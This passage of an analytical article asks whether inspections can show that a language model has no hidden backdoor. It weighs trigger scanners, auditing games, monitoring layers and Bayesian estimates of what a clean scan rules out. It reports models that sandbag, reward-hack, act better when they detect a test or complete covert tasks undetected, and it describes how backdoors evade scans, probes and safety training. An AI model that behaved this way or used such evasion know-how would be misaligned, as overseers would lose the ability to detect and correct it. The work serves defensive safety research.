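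To rule out a known kind of backdoor, inspectors have to define that kind and measure how often their method detects it. They should test the method on backdoors that were not used to build the detector, in models similar to the one they are inspecting. For example, the trigger scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors with no false alarms. If a model has a 10% chance of containing such a backdoor, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1.3%. But all 41 backdoors had the same trigger and the same output, so the detection rate may not hold for others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

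*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example of such a trigger. The scanner works only if the model leaks its trigger. For a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, only one of 512 unprompted texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

A perfect score on one set of backdoors can also be weak evidence that a method will detect others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that identifies one token of the trigger phrase from a fine-tuned language model's weights, without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Even for new backdoors from the same source, that result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of nearly one in five. The method then failed on backdoors that Khilar had trained to counter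 it. The trigger was still visible at individual places in the weights of all eight of those models, but the rule for combining the places no longer ranked it first. Ordinary backdoors and backdoors designed to evade the method therefore need separate detection rates.

The claim that a model has no hidden conditional behavior is much broader. Almost everything a language model does is conditional (it answers in French if the user writes in French), so the inspectors must first say which conditional behaviors are unwanted. They must then cover every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens, so nobody can test them all. A trigger can also be a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model; *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks of both kinds. A model with a fine-tuning trigger could pass every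 test of its responses and misbehave only after a customer had trained it further.

The inspectors can't test every input, so they would need an argument from the weights that covers all inputs. If every backdoor had to run through a single neuron, they could stimulate each neuron in turn and watch the output, which would be a finite task even for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. No such shortcut exists for a backdoor spread over an unknown combination of many neurons, and the hardness proofs suggest that there is no fast way to find some specially constructed backdoors.

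### A clean scan in numbers

How much a scan can rule out depends on whether backdoors are localized, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. A scan catches 95% of localized backdoors and 15% of distributed ones, and it wrongly flags 5% of clean models. The table shows the results for 1,000 such models, both when four in five backdoors are localized and when an adaptive attacker distributes all of them.

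| | Four in five localized | All distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 100 | 100 |
| Backdoored models that the scan flags | 79 | 15 |
| Backdoored models that pass | 21 | 85 |
| Clean models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | 64% | 25% |

In the first situation, the clean scan cuts the chance of a backdoor to about a quarter of what it was. In the second, the inspectors learn almost nothing from the same clean scan.

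More generally, if a share d of backdoors is distributed, the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is

(5 + 80d) / (860 + 80d)

When d is one half, this is 5%. Even a scan that caught every localized backdoor would only lower the 2.4% to 1.9% and would leave the 9.0% unchanged, because most of the backdoors that get through are distributed, even in the first situation (17 of the 21).

The value of d is hard to estimate because it depends on who might have attacked the model. Inspectors can't estimate it from published trojans, because most of their designers weren't trying to evade this particular scan. The 15% is also optimistic, since an attacker who can run the scan in advance will release only backdoors that pass it. A clean result would then raise the chance of a backdoor from 10% to 10.5%, because the scan flags some clean models but never the attacker's.

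The 10% is also an assumption. If the starting chance were 1%, a clean scan would lower it to 0.2% in the first situation and 0.9% in the second. A laboratory that trusts its staff and data may have good reason to start with a low number, but that confidence comes from its security rather than the scan.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group hides something in a model and another group tries to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning it aimed for high scores in training by unintended means. Its developers had also trained it to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

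The result shows that auditors can find a hidden objective that they don't know in advance. It is weaker evidence about triggers, because an objective like this can affect the model's answers in many situations, giving auditors many chances to notice it, while a backdoor may affect only prompts that contain one secret phrase. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

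Human teams are scarce and can't repeat the same audit, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to admit it. They told the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, that each model had a planted behavior, and allowed it ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued.

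Tools that inspect the model's internals helped less. On models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

In one of the 14 behaviors, which comes close to a backdoor, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behavior, but making the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training. The model therefore leaked its trigger, much as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner requires.

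The agent also failed when its tools gave it relevant evidence. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator would probably do better with the same tools, so these results don't set a limit on what internal inspection can achieve. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations.

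All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor finds a planted behavior but not how often a report of "we found nothing" is correct. A test of that would need to include unmodified models and ask the auditor which ones are clean. The group that plants the behaviors would also need access to the auditor's tools, or the result would apply only to attackers who don't take those tools into account.

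### What laboratories do and claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown as "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that is unknown and context-dependent, which would include a hidden trigger, it claims only that the expected harm is low. That could be true even if a backdoor exists, provided the backdoor is unlikely to fire or other safeguards would limit the damage. The report also rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, which likewise does not rule out a hidden trigger. It lists among its limitations that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

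Anthropic's system cards, which document each new model, use similar language. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Observed behavior, rather than a discovery inside the network, therefore changed the assessment. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 left the risk at "low".

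Anthropic uses internal inspection mainly to interpret behavior it has already seen. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the analysis of internals in its section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. One use is to check whether a model knows it is being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readouts linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post, gives these figures and argues that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without an estimate, it is hard to know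 how far to discount good behavior in the audit.

OpenAI has begun to organize its assurances as safety cases, a practice borrowed from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could include a claim that a model has no hidden triggers, but that claim would need the same evidence as any other claim of absence.

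In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including alignment of the model, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The sandboxes contain models during research. Once staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely, and after release it also guards against misuse. Most of these layers limit what a misbehaving model can do, so they are useful even if nobody can prove that the model has no backdoor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds static evaluations for known risks and adversarial auditing, and discusses the limits of each method. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that the company has also invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards on site. Outside assessors make a statement about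 a model more credible, but they don't change what a clean scan can rule out.

Inspection can also continue while a model is in use. Activation probes are the first layer of the monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. A probe only has to detect the misbehavior once the trigger has appeared, so it doesn't have to find the backdoor while it is dormant. However, in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues defeated activation monitors by optimizing models against them.

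### Reasons for more confidence, and their limits

The example may be too pessimistic in assuming an adaptive attacker. An outsider who slips poisoned documents into the training data has much less control than a supply-chain attacker. Ordinary poisoning of image classifiers usually produces a concentrated backdoor, and Xu and colleagues couldn't make their pruning-resistant attack work by changing only the data. For a model that a laboratory trained itself, the 2.4% may therefore be closer to the truth than the 9.0%.

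But Wang and colleagues' data-poisoning attack, DSA, survived two pruning defenses even though it altered only images and labels. Bailey and colleagues found that an attacker who can only poison data can still partly hide a backdoor from detectors by using a complex trigger or a small amount of poison. A laboratory also has to consider insiders and intruders who could tamper with training. Suppose a quarter of the backdoors come from such people, who always distribute them, and a fifth of the rest are distributed. Then d is 40%, and the chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is 4.1%.

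Developers have another advantage over someone who downloads a finished model, because they also have the training data and earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training). Inspectors can compare the suspect model with a second model and look for what changed. In the Harry Potter experiment, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored 512 texts by how the suspect model's activations differed from those of a second model, and the one relevant text stood out. This narrowed the search for the trigger but did not identify it.

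Comparing checkpoints only helps if the earlier one is clean. POTS is a detector that tracks how a model's weights drift between checkpoints. *BackFlush* (2026) criticizes it for treating early poisoning as normal and for missing backdoors that an attacker inserts after the initial training. Gaperon's developers planted their triggers during pretraining, so two later checkpoints could both respond to a trigger in the same way.

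Searching the training data is no easier, because the poison can be a tiny share of the text, as it was for Souly and colleagues' models, and the searcher needs some idea of what to look for. Poisoned examples can also look harmless individually, like the lists of numbers behind Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor.

Some hidden behaviors may arise by accident, for example because a flaw in the training data rewards bad behavior in rare circumstances. Nobody designed these to evade a scan, so the assumption of an attacker who always spreads a backdoor across the network doesn't apply to them. A detector's performance on ordinary backdoors might be a better guide to whether it would find them.

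An inspection might be poor at finding accidental behaviors, because most detectors learned from backdoors with a deliberate trigger and a single target behavior, and an accidental behavior need not have either. Nobody can supply its trigger for a test, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect behaviors that emerge more diffusely to be harder to audit than planted ones. Training can also hide a behavior without anyone intending it. If a laboratory keeps retraining a model until a scan comes back clean, it may select for behavior that the scan can't detect. OpenAI's account of its monitoring system has a section on how to avoid giving agents an incentive to evade it. A capable model might also hide some of its behavior itself. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, although its monitoring of real use found no long-term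 strategic deception.

The most promising reply is that inspection can be combined with other checks. In the example, 85 distributed backdoors passed the scan. Suppose two further checks each catch half of the backdoors that reach them and never flag a clean model. About 21 backdoors remain, and the chance that a model that passes has a backdoor falls from 9.0% to 2.4%, as low as in the favorable case. This assumes that the checks fail independently. If the same feature of a backdoor lets it pass the scan and both checks, the additional checks add nothing, and an attacker who knows about them will look for such a feature.

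Provenance records, which track where data and weights came from and who changed them, are useful because they don't depend on how a backdoor works inside the network. They can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest. The records also have to cover the inspection tools. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only a sparse autoencoder's decoder, the part that turns features back into activations. When they inserted the autoencoder into an unmodified language model, the model added attacker-chosen code to its answers, in one version only when a cue appeared in the prompt. The autoencoder still assigned the same features to any given activation, so checking those features alone would not have exposed the change. An autoencoder whose output isn't fed back into the model couldn't cause this.

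Behavioral tests can catch a distributed backdoor as easily as a localized one if a test includes the trigger. If one random prompt in a million contains the trigger, a million random prompts have a 63% chance of including it at least once, but an attacker can choose a far rarer phrase. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, so the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is relevant here.

A laboratory could also try to remove backdoors without first finding them. One method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's activations to provoke bad behavior and trains the model to behave well anyway. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers in the models tested, but this doesn't guarantee removal in general. Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through several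 other forms of safety training, and Sparse Backdoor often survived fine-tuning. Researchers could tell that these backdoors had survived because they had the triggers. A laboratory with a suspect model can plant backdoors in a copy and measure how many the training removes, but it can't run the same check on a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.
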